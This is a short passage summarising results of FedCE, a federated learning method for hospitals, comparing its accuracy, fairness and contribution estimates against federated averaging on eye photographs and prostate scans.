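On the eye photographs, FedCE raised the average score from 78.27 under federated averaging to 83.08 and reduced the standard deviation across sources from 18.66 to 12.70. On the prostate scans, the average rose only from 87.82 to 88.31. In the best-performing version of the method, the hospitals' estimated contributions correlated with leave-one-out scores at 0.95 on the eye photographs and 0.93 on the prostate scans.

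The fifth source of eye photographs, whose images differed most from the rest, did worse under every shared model than it did alone. It scored 79.77 alone, 40.81 under federated averaging, 33.79 under the cosine scheme and 57.30 under FedCE. The fairness score barely reflected FedCE's improvement, rising only from 88.82 to 88.94 out of 100. The sources averaged 86.51 when they trained alone, so even FedCE was worse than no collaboration on these photographs.

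FedCE still shows that a collaboration can measure contributions without deliberately weakening anyone's model. Hospitals could use the estimates to divide money or credit while all their patients benefit from the same model. A hospital like the fifth source should keep its standalone model for diagnosis, but could be paid for data that help the others.
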